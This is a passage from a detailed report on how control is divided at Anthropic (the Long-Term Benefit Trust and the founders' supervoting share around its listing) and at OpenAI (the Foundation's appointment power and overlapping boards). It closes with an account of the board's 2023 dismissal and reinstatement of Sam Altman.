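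They cannot replace the Trust's directors either. Only the Class T share elects them, and the founders' 50.1% does not apply to those seats.

Removing the Trust's seats would require changing the charter or using a mechanism already in it. A charter amendment normally starts with the board and needs a majority of the shareholder vote, which the founders have. But Delaware law also gives a class of stock its own vote on an amendment that would harm its rights. The Trust is the only holder of Class T, so under that default rule it could veto such an amendment.

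A company can provide another route in advance, such as a charter clause that turns the Class T share into an ordinary share once certain other holders agree. The Trust would then lose its seats without an amendment, so its veto would not help.

The charter in force before the listing had a strict conversion clause of this kind. According to loops, section IV(D)4(b) required a supermajority of several classes of share and the Trust's consent to convert Class T into common stock. Because loops found no other override in the charter, the supermajority override that the designers described in 2023 was presumably in the unpublished trust agreement.

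The old charter implied that the Trust was a party to a second unpublished document, a voting agreement, which loops thought might have restricted which directors the Trust could choose. But the Trust had a right to advance notice if Anthropic planned to transfer a sufficiently capable model or if a majority of the shares was about to change hands, which gave it time to respond through its directors.

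Mowshowitz reads the new arrangement as letting the founders "with the employees" overrule the Trust, but he says so only in a one-line takeaway and doesn't give the clause or the share of votes needed. The prospectus cover lends his reading some support, since Anthropic created Class E solely to give employees a vote on "certain limited matters", which may well include the future of the Trust. The natural reading is that overruling the Trust requires approval from both the founders and the employees, but not from the trustees.

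If so, the power to override the Trust has moved since 2023, when a supermajority of stockholders held it. On Mowshowitz's reading, people who work at Anthropic now hold it, and public shareholders could neither start an override nor stop one. This protects the Trust from impatient fund managers, but it also lets the executives whom the Trust is supposed to check remove that check if their staff agree.

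How much protection employees provide would depend on the voting threshold. A popular chief executive might quickly win half of the Class E votes, but if the charter required three-quarters, a minority of worried employees could save the Trust. If employees voted through ordinary shares instead, a two-thirds majority of the general vote, for instance, would require the founders to add 16.6 percentage points to their 50.1%, or about a third of all the Class A votes. Their own Class A shares would supply some of these, and employees and other investors would have to supply the rest.

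Employees would not necessarily approve whatever the founders wanted. Those who test a model may know more about its dangers than any trustee, and enough of them can refuse together to make punishment difficult. But they also work for the founders, and those who own Anthropic stock would lose money if the Trust's directors held back a profitable product. They would be most useful as a check when the founders wanted to take a risk that the technical staff thought reckless. If the staff also wanted to press ahead, the Trust would face opposition from both groups.

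### What happens as the founders leave

The Class F share has no expiry date, according to The Legal 500. UA.News reports that the founders' votes do not depend on their economic stake or shrink over time. A founder could sell nearly every ordinary share and keep the same vote inside Founder LLC.

The share ends once "most" of the founders are out of the picture, according to KSL.com. If that means four departures out of seven, the share would survive with four founders left, and three of them, a majority, could direct the 50.1% that takes four founders to direct today. Departures also make deadlock more likely, since the founders could split evenly if six or four remained, though not if five did.

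If a "continuing" founder is one who still works at Anthropic, the board can affect who votes the Class F share, because it can dismiss executives. A board with a full Trust majority could in principle dismiss enough founders to end the share altogether. The founders could seek employees' support to try to overrule the Trust. Neither side would act lightly, but whichever acted first would have a large advantage.

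Once the Class F share is gone, Class A holders will have the whole general vote and will elect three directors without the founders' control. The board will then be staggered, with three-year terms. A hostile bidder that bought most of the Class A shares and won all three seats as they came up would still be a minority on the board for as long as the Trust elected the other four directors.

The staggered board would matter more if the Trust lost its special share and shareholders elected all seven directors. A bidder would then need two annual meetings to win control, and the existing board could use the time to find another buyer or make its case. The same delay would protect directors even if ordinary shareholders thought they were doing a bad job.

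This sequence supports Mowshowitz's prediction that the Trust will eventually run Anthropic. The founders can overrule the Trust for now, but if doing so requires their share, it may become impossible when that share disappears. The Trust would then continue to elect most of the board with no organised rival, and could become the strongest institution in the company.

Anthropic also planned for the Class T share to pass to someone else, or to cease to exist, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". KSL.com reports that even if the new holder had no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the public benefit. But that obligation doesn't bind the holder, so a holder who cared only about profit could choose directors who shared that view, and Delaware's lenient balancing test would rarely stop them.

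### The case for the founders' share, and the case against it

Anthropic's filing describes the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The argument for giving them control is that it shields the company from market pressure. When a public company delays a product, its share price is likely to fall, and unhappy shareholders can then replace its directors or sell to a bidder who promises to move faster. With 50.1% of the general vote, the founders can ignore the threat of replacement and refuse a sale.

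The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* observes that without such shares, the founders' economic stake would have given them only a limited voice among public shareholders. It adds that these shares are common in technology companies, and that Mark Zuckerberg has them at Meta. Anthropic's version spreads the power across seven founders, who have stayed together for more than five years, while Meta and SpaceX each concentrate it in one person.

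The Trust is also new and has often been short of members. If it chose poor directors, or if its trustees drifted from the mission, the founders could use their three seats and their veto over mergers to limit the damage. The best argument for having both institutions is that each can guard against the other's failure, as long as neither finds a way to remove the other.

The arrangement did not seem to deter buyers at the listing. The offering price of $83 was above the preliminary range of $70 to $78 reported in Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, and the shares closed at $88.91 on Friday 20 November, according to Zinner. Investors may have trusted the founders, or they may have wanted a stake in a fast-growing AI company badly enough to accept almost any terms. The price does not show which explanation is right, or whether the arrangement is good for people who own no shares.

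The main objection is that nobody can vote the founders out. Shareholders in an ordinary company can eventually replace a board that performs badly, but Protos quotes the prospectus's warning that Class A buyers cannot change the outcome of a shareholder vote or a director election "regardless of how they vote". The trustees choose their own successors, so no outside group elects them, and the public, whom the arrangement is meant to protect, has no vote.

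Anthropic is frank with investors about what this could cost them. UA.News lists several risks from the prospectus:

- The structure could make it harder to complete a merger or tender offer that the company does not want, or to remove directors.
- The interests of the Trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders.
- The model has no direct precedent among public companies.

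The Straits Times quotes a further warning that decisions may conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic also warns that it may delay or abandon opportunities in pursuit of its public purpose. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of what the founders will do. They make it harder for shareholders to claim later that they were not warned.

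In the Lawfare podcast *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) discussed the filing with Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who studies unequal voting rights and companies that promise to serve more than their shareholders. They considered what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. That would take more than founders who can resist shareholders, because the founders may want the profit themselves.

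Each founder's remaining stake was worth more than $18 billion at the top of the preliminary price range. The Straits Times reports that the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. That weakens their personal incentive considerably, but the other 20% would still be worth more than $3.6 billion to each founder. The trustees have no such stake, so on this point the Trust passes Tallarita and Frazier's test more easily than Founder LLC does.

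Shareholders are only one source of commercial pressure. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Some suppliers have rights over when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it misses rent, although Zinner notes that this does not show any supplier has used those rights to apply pressure. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. If Anthropic delayed a model, Founder LLC's votes could stop shareholders from replacing three directors in response, but the company would still have to pay for its computing capacity while a competitor sold a similar model.

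## OpenAI's nonprofit parent and its power over the company's board

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of OpenAI Group, and OpenAI has no founders' share or outside trust. This gives the Foundation more formal control than Anthropic's Trust has. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors are also directors of OpenAI Group, so most of the people who could replace the company's board also sit on it.

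### From one board to two

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most kinds of work at least as well as people. OpenAI was incorporated as a "non-stock corporation", which has no shareholders to elect its directors, according to the certificate of incorporation it filed with California's charity regulator (OpenAI, 2017).

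OpenAI's directors chose one another under bylaws from January 2016, which let a majority of the board add or remove members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman*. The earliest tax filings listed three directors, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and an employee called Chris Clark, but it is unclear who picked them. By 2019 the board had eight members, and Musk had left after a feud with Altman.

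In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors. Any profit above 100 times the value of an investor's original holding would have gone back to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The subsidiary's operating agreement also put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit, according to Not For Private Gain, a group of legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee who campaigned against the later restructuring. The nonprofit's board managed both organizations. It dismissed Altman as chief executive in 2023 and then reinstated him.

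In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control. A new public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, and the nonprofit would fund charitable work in areas such as health care and education. OpenAI wanted a structure that could attract far more capital. In May 2025, it said that it could not supply as much AI as people wanted, and that making its services broadly available would take hundreds of billions of dollars.

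By then OpenAI had dropped the part of the plan that removed the nonprofit from control. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit's board had decided to stay in control after consulting civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the attorneys general more of the credit, attributing the change to "engagement and prompting" by Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. Jennings had opened a review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. She and Bonta had leverage because state attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI needed them not to object.

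OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the capped-profit company became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no limit on returns. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the result in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) as "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls it a large improvement on the December 2024 plan but a significant downgrade from the old structure, in which the nonprofit managed the company directly. The nonprofit also lost the right to govern AGI itself, which OpenAI had previously reserved for it.

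### How the Foundation fills the company's board

The Foundation's power comes from special shares called Class N common stock. (Anthropic also has a Class N, but it carries almost no votes.) While the Foundation holds its Class N stock, its board alone can appoint directors of OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it can also replace them at any time. To add a director, the Foundation's board would vote at its own meeting, and other shareholders would have no say.

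Shareholders have some power to remove directors, which OpenAI's summary leaves out. Not For Private Gain reports that the company's charter lets shareholders dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, but they cannot remove more than a third of the board (three of nine directors) in any twelve months. Only the Foundation can appoint replacements.

Shareholders would find it very hard to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes. When the recapitalisation closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, the required 66.7% must come from the other 74%, or about nine in ten of the shares the Foundation does not own. Its opponents could not reach that threshold without Microsoft. The Foundation's protection will weaken if new share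 issues reduce its stake, though at 20% its opponents would still need five-sixths of the other shares.

No outside group elects the Foundation's directors. Nobody has announced a change to the Foundation's governance rules since the restructuring. If the 2016 rule still applies, any six of the eleven directors can decide who joins or leaves the Foundation's board. Those six can also decide who sits on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees also choose their own successors, but they control a smaller share of Anthropic's board than the Foundation does of OpenAI's.

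The Foundation also has to approve certain company decisions in writing. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists six:

- amending the company's corporate governance guidelines;
- changing the part of its charter that states the mission;
- selling the company or its material assets;
- issuing more Class N stock;
- creating or issuing other stock that can vote on the election of directors, with an exception for some Class B common stock;
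- changing the charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the rights of the Class N holder.

Together, these provisions stop the company from diluting the Foundation's power without its consent, but the Foundation can still give the power away. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to part with the Class N stock.

### What Microsoft and other investors have instead

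Microsoft owns slightly more of OpenAI Group than the Foundation does but appoints none of the company's directors. Microsoft's influence comes mostly from contracts. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft keeps rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first, and that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. In return, Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its rights to any consumer hardware OpenAI makes.

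These contracts do not let Microsoft outvote anyone, but OpenAI has promised to spend $250 billion with Microsoft and needs revenue to pay for it. Microsoft's rights under the old arrangement excluded AGI, so OpenAI could have built AGI and decided not to sell it. Not For Private Gain points out that this exclusion is gone.

Other shareholders hold conventional stock, whose value rises and falls with the company's. They share the power to remove directors by a two-thirds vote, and they can vote on mergers and similar events, as Delaware law allows any company's shareholders to do. A merger would still need the Foundation's approval even if shareholders voted for it.

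### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

Not For Private Gain counts 20 commitments that OpenAI made in exchange for the two attorneys general not objecting. These include the Foundation's appointment power and its six approval rights, so OpenAI is not free to rewrite them as it could internal rules.

OpenAI Group's charter departs furthest from ordinary company law on safety and security issues, where it suspends directors' usual PBC balancing duty. On these issues, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest".

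Suppose a new model passes the company's tests, but researchers there then report a worrying behaviour, and a three-month delay to study it would cost $2 billion in sales. A director of an ordinary PBC could count the shareholders' loss as a reason to release the model, but the rule would bar a director of OpenAI Group from doing so. An OpenAI Group director who wanted to release it anyway could usually find a reason in the mission itself, by arguing that people would benefit from the model or that OpenAI needs the money to stay at the front of the field and make AGI safe.

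The rule's scope also depends on what counts as a safety and security issue, and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. A decision to release a model with dangerous abilities plainly qualifies. Lobbying against a safety law apparently does not, which Not For Private Gain regrets. It is debatable whether a contract to supply the military qualifies.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a release, must remain a committee of the Foundation. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all of its board and committee meetings, and receives everything the company's directors regularly receive. The company must also give the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about how much the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides.

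OpenAI's commitments require a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, which means that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgement. But the company's own board decides whether a relationship is compromising. Only independent directors may sit on its audit and risk, pay, and nominations committees. Anyone who sits on both the company's and the Foundation's boards must have annual training on the different duties of each role. The company's chief compliance officer provides this training with outside lawyers, so the company helps to teach Foundation directors the limits of their duties to the company.

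The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to

- a change of control at OpenAI Group,
- a change to the company's mission,
- an amendment that removes its sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens its Class N rights, or
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The notice period starts only once California's attorney general has all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review them. This gives the attorney general time to object or go to court, but not a veto. The Delaware Department of Justice also lists advance notice of significant governance changes among its conditions.

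Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed all these commitments in September 2026 and found that the Foundation still had its Class N stock and that nobody had amended the company's charter. The group was less sure about the rest. For example, it could find no public confirmation that the three independent committees existed, and it rated the company "potentially noncompliant" on the duty to consider only the mission. That rating is based on a series of security incidents, not on evidence of what directors discussed, so it raises the possibility of a breach but doesn't establish one.

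### Who sits on which board

When the recapitalisation closed, the Foundation had nine directors, according to the technology news site Neowin. All except Zico Kolter, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, were also to sit on the company's board. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, has since left both boards, and the Foundation has added three directors. In July 2026, it announced David Vélez and Robin Vince as directors of both entities. In September, it appointed Paul Christiano to its own board only.

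The table gives the membership after Christiano's appointment. The professional backgrounds of the longer-serving directors come from a list by The Information.

| Person | Background | Foundation board | OpenAI Group board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bret Taylor | Co-founder of Sierra (AI software); former co-chief executive, Salesforce | Chair | Chair |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | Director | Director |
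| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive, Quora | Director | Director |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive, Gates Foundation | Director | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general; former director, US National Security Agency | Director | Director |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Chief executive, Global Infrastructure Partners (part of BlackRock) | Director | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel, Sony | Director | Director |
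| David Vélez | Founder and chief executive, Nubank | Director | Director |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive, BNY (bank) | Director | Director |
| Zico Kolter | Professor, Carnegie Mellon University | Director; chairs the SSC | Non-voting observer |
| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | Director; member of the SSC | Non-voting observer |

Everyone on the company's board also sits on the Foundation's board. The share of Foundation directors who sit on both has fallen slightly, from eight of nine at the closing to nine of eleven.

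Christiano, a former trustee of Anthropic's Trust, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He is still a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models. At the Center, he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

According to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), he wrote that he sees a significant risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the near term. He joined even though he believes the industry, OpenAI included, is not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that OpenAI could reduce it considerably if it rose to the occasion.

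### Do Kolter and Christiano satisfy the two-director rule?

OpenAI had until 28 October 2026 to ensure that two Foundation directors were not also directors of the company. Kolter was always going to be one. Whether Christiano counts as the other depends slightly on which state's wording applies.

According to Delaware's summary, the nonprofit should have "at least two directors", including the SSC's chair, who do not serve on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano are two such directors. They may attend the company's board meetings, but only as observers, who cannot vote and are not directors of the company. OpenAI had always planned to make the second director an observer.

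It is less clear whether Christiano meets the requirement in California's memorandum that, in addition to the chair, "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is its term for the nonprofit) serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year. He qualifies if "current" means in office when the deadline arrives, but not if it means in office when OpenAI signed in October 2025. In the latter case, one of the directors then in office should have left the company's board. OpenAI's own description fits that reading, since it promised that a second director would "transition to serving exclusively on the Foundation Board".

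The second reading is more sensible. The rule exists so that a few people can judge the company without being responsible for running it, and someone who has never sat on the company's board is at least as well placed to do that as someone who has just left it. Not For Private Gain, a critic of OpenAI, read the rule the same way in November 2025 and urged OpenAI to meet it by appointing a new director with relevant expertise. Its September 2026 review still listed the requirement as open, but mentioned only the two July appointments and not Christiano. Christiano and Kolter very probably satisfy both states. California could argue otherwise from the word "current", but it would gain little.

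### Can the Foundation oversee a board made up of its own directors?

OpenAI says it shares directors between its nonprofit and company boards so that the mission and the company's commercial success "advance together", and to "avoid fragmented governance". Two separate boards could give the same executives conflicting instructions or be deadlocked for months. Directors who sit on both boards also know what is happening inside the company, which Anthropic's trustees may not.

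Before October 2025, a single board both guarded OpenAI's mission and managed its business. The recapitalisation separated the two roles slightly, since Kolter and Christiano now guard the mission without managing the business.

Critics reply that the Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors means little if the same people sit on both boards. Suppose the company's board approves a large contract that makes money but, in the view of some directors, harms the mission. The Foundation could replace the directors who voted for it, but because those directors also sit on the Foundation's board, they would have to decide that their own votes were wrong and remove themselves from the company's board.

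The numbers show how little room two outsiders have. Any six directors who agree on the company's board are also a majority of the Foundation's eleven. Kolter and Christiano can therefore change the outcome only when the company's nine directors split five to four, because they can turn a losing four into a winning six. They cannot do so by themselves in any less evenly divided case. (The SSC's power over safety decisions is separate and does not need a vote of the full Foundation board.)

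Dismissing the chief executive is a partial exception, because it takes more than a simple majority. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), the bylaws adopted in October 2025 require the support of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough before. The analysis comes from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk had an interest in making the change look bad, but the threshold is a matter of record, and OpenAI could easily dispute it if it were wrong.

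Altman is the only employee on the company's board, so eight directors would vote on his dismissal and six would have to agree. If only four agreed, the attempt would fail. But at the Foundation, those four could form a majority of six with Kolter and Christiano, remove Altman's supporters from the company's board and appoint other people. The new directors would still decide for themselves whether to dismiss him. This route is slow and drastic, but it would be impossible if all eleven people sat on both boards, since four would then be a minority on each.

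The critics' point is weaker on safety and security, where a director has the same legal duty on both boards because the company's charter also requires them to consider only the mission. A shared director therefore has no conflicting legal duties when deciding whether a model is safe to release. The conflict remains in everything else the Foundation has to judge, such as a merger, a stock market listing or the choice of directors. On those matters, the company's directors may weigh shareholders' returns, while the Foundation's directors must serve the mission and the public.

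Directors can have personal ties to OpenAI despite their matching legal duties. Vélez and Vince both run companies that OpenAI features on its website as customers, and Not For Private Gain argues that most members of the two boards have business connections that could affect their judgement. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation also has a financial interest in the company. Its shares were worth about $130 billion at the closing, and it will receive more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The money is for charity, not the directors, but a delay that hurts the company also hurts the Foundation's budget.

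The public evidence is mixed on whether the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman, as Transformer says they do. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the SSC had formally asked for delays to two models and had met no resistance. Those requests were a real use of the Foundation's power, but they came from a committee whose chair is not on the company's board, so they are weak evidence of what the nine directors who sit on both boards would do.

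In less reassuring testimony, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company. As of September 2026, the Foundation had hired people to give money away but had no chief executive. Part-time directors without staff depend on the company's executives for nearly everything they know about it, whichever board they are sitting on.

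OpenAI's best argument for shared directors is that they are well informed, but its use of observers weakens that argument. Kolter attends the company's board meetings and receives its papers without being a director. If he can be well informed that way, so could a majority of the Foundation's board. Beyond that, shared directors make the two boards less likely to disagree. This is useful for running a business, and investors may well value it, but a parent that never disagrees with its subsidiary provides little oversight.

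Not For Private Gain argues that if most of the Foundation's directors put the company first, their power to appoint the company's board will mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cites a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover by Musk. A structure that keeps out a hostile bidder can also protect a cautious decision from impatient investors, but only if the directors want to be cautious.

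### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI has been preparing to go public without committing to a date. In June 2026, the company had submitted a confidential draft prospectus to the US securities regulator, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked the appointment of Vélez and Vince in July to a possible listing in 2027. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said he thought the company would be ready in 2027, according to Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*.

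A stock market listing would not by itself change who appoints OpenAI Group's board. As long as the Foundation keeps its Class N stock, public shareholders will have no vote on who becomes a director. Anthropic's public shareholders, by contrast, have a minority vote on three seats.

Selling new shares would slightly weaken the Foundation's ability to block the removal of directors. If OpenAI sold new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company, the Foundation's 26% stake would fall to 23.4%, and opponents would need about 87% of the other shares to remove a director against its wishes, down from 90%. Removal would be harder still if the rule counts all shares and not just those that vote, because many small investors never vote.

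OpenAI Group would probably qualify as a controlled company under stock exchange rules, since one holder appoints its whole board. Anthropic used this status to put its president on the nominating committee, KSL.com reported. OpenAI could not do the same with Altman while its agreement with California is in force, because it promised that the committee would have only independent directors, which is a stricter rule than the stock exchange would impose.

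A public prospectus would also have to explain the structure in much more detail than OpenAI has so far, as Anthropic's prospectus did for the Trust. OpenAI has not yet published the contract that gives the SSC its approval right, or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that both this right and the Foundation's appointment power will continue after a listing.

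OpenAI has not announced any plan to weaken the Foundation's power over the company's board, but investors or their bankers might ask for ordinary voting shares. Creating shares that elect directors would generally need the Foundation's written approval, and ending the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors would require 21 days' advance notice to California. The nine directors who sit on both boards could propose such a change as the company's board and, after the notice period, approve it as a majority of the Foundation's board.

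## The dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 and its reversal

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. Formally, those directors governed the whole of OpenAI and chose their own successors, and no investor or employee could vote to remove them.

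### Six directors, four signatures

Six people sat on the board. Altman ran the company with Greg Brockman, its president, who also chaired the board. Ilya Sutskever was a co-founder and the chief scientist. The other three came from outside the company and owned no shares in it: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

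Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, reports that on 16 November Sutskever and the three outsiders signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The four were a majority of the six-member board, and OpenAI's bylaws let a majority remove a director in writing, without a meeting or warning. Under Delaware's usual rule, written consent must be unanimous, so Altman and Brockman could have insisted on a meeting. They would still have lost the vote, but they would have heard the charges first and could have answered them.

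The four had a majority only because Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had resigned from the board earlier in 2023 and nobody had replaced them. With those three, the board would have had nine members, and a majority would have required five votes. Sutskever testified two years later that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and that he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

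### From Friday to Wednesday

The directors told Altman on a video call that he was dismissed, minutes before they told the public. They wrote in the announcement (OpenAI, 2023) that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board's work. They gave no example. Brockman was to lose his position as board chair but stay on as president. He resigned within hours, and several researchers also left.

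Soon afterwards, executives met the directors and warned them that OpenAI would collapse unless Altman returned, and that a collapse would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that letting the company collapse would be consistent with the mission. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that he did not think this was such a case.

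On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman returned to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. Murati wanted to rehire Altman. That night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, and said it "firmly stands by its decision" to dismiss Altman.

On Monday, Microsoft announced it would hire Altman and Brockman, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter telling the board to resign. Sutskever signed it too. He later said he regretted his part in the dismissal, Fortune (2023) reported.

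On Tuesday 21 November, the directors agreed to reinstate Altman as chief executive, and he resumed the post on 22 November. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor joined as chair, along with the economist Larry Summers. Altman and Brockman returned to the company without board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

Altman testified in 2026 that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed a new board, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. When Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors could still outvote him three to one and nobody else could dismiss them, but they reversed the decision themselves.

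### Why directors with a majority gave way

More than 750 employees, by Field's count, signed the letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft. Another common figure is 745 out of about 770. Either way, about 97% of the staff signed. If they had left, the nonprofit would still have controlled the company, but almost nobody would have remained to run its models or build new ones.

A signature is weak evidence of what each person wanted. Not signing became riskier as more people signed, and Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not back Altman. But the directors had to respond to the threat to leave, whatever the signers' motives.

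Many employees also stood to lose money. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded, so the sale was a rare chance for employees to turn them into cash. If the sale fell through and the staff left, the shares could have lost much of their value. The Information reported that the dismissal put the sale at risk, and later that the sale would go ahead after Altman's return.

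Nobody can tell from the signatures how many people had the sale in mind. Sutskever owned equity and signed, but he testified that he was not worried about losing it. The outside directors owned no shares, which left them free to put the mission first but also meant they were imposing a loss on the staff that they would not bear themselves.

Microsoft made the employees' threat to resign much easier to carry out. Nadella testified that within 24 hours of the dismissal, the company had finished the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and potentially much of the staff, according to The American Bazaar. The 750 employees could have moved there as a group and kept working under Altman, instead of each having to find a new job. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023 and had no seat on its board, but it had more influence that week than a seat would have given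 it.

Nadella had business reasons to act regardless of the board's case against Altman. Courthouse News reports that he wanted to reassure Microsoft's customers and to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new AI company or working for Google or Elon Musk.

Sutskever testified that the directors discussed a merger that weekend in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had contacted the other first. He recalled that, on a call with the board, Dario and Daniela Amodei were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Earlier press reports said that Dario Amodei had simply declined to negotiate. A merger would have given the board a management team that did not depend on Altman. Without it, the board had only Shear, and most of the staff would not work for him.

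The board also gave people little reason to take its side. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors about why they had fired Altman, and he called the situation "amateur city". According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, even Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing.

Toner has since said that the directors told almost nobody except their lawyers because they believed Altman would go to war with them if he got any hint of their plans. Sutskever had the same fear, and testified that if Altman learned of the discussions he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks*, accepts that the danger was real but doesn't think it excuses what followed. He points out that the directors had talked for weeks without a leak, and could have used that time to prepare a clear statement and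 to ask the executives who had complained to go on the record.

Mowshowitz is right that the need for secrecy before the announcement did not justify silence after it. But much of the directors' evidence came from Murati, whom they had just put in charge, and they could not easily describe it without exposing her. Toner testified that Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team how much she had influenced the directors in their conversations.

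### What the directors said they had not been told

Toner gave her fullest public account in a podcast interview in May 2024. Her best-known complaint was that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without informing the board in advance. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quoted her in its headline: "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter".

The forum post *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)* quotes her as saying that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. She said he had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he regularly claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in the company. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes.

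The ChatGPT example is the most famous, but it is the weakest evidence of deceit, because a chief executive might not mention a launch that he does not expect to matter. It still shows how little the board knew about the company it was supposed to oversee, since its members learned of a major product at the same time as everyone else. The other two complaints are more serious. A director with an undisclosed interest cannot honestly count as independent, and a board with wrong information about safety checks cannot tell whether a model has passed them.

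McCauley described the same problem in a recorded deposition that jurors saw in May 2026. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She spoke of "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behaviour, and of a culture in which others copied his dishonesty.

While cross-examining Altman, Musk's lawyer listed four witnesses (Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley) who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them. Altman answered that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it, The Mendocino Voice reports.

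### The WilmerHale review

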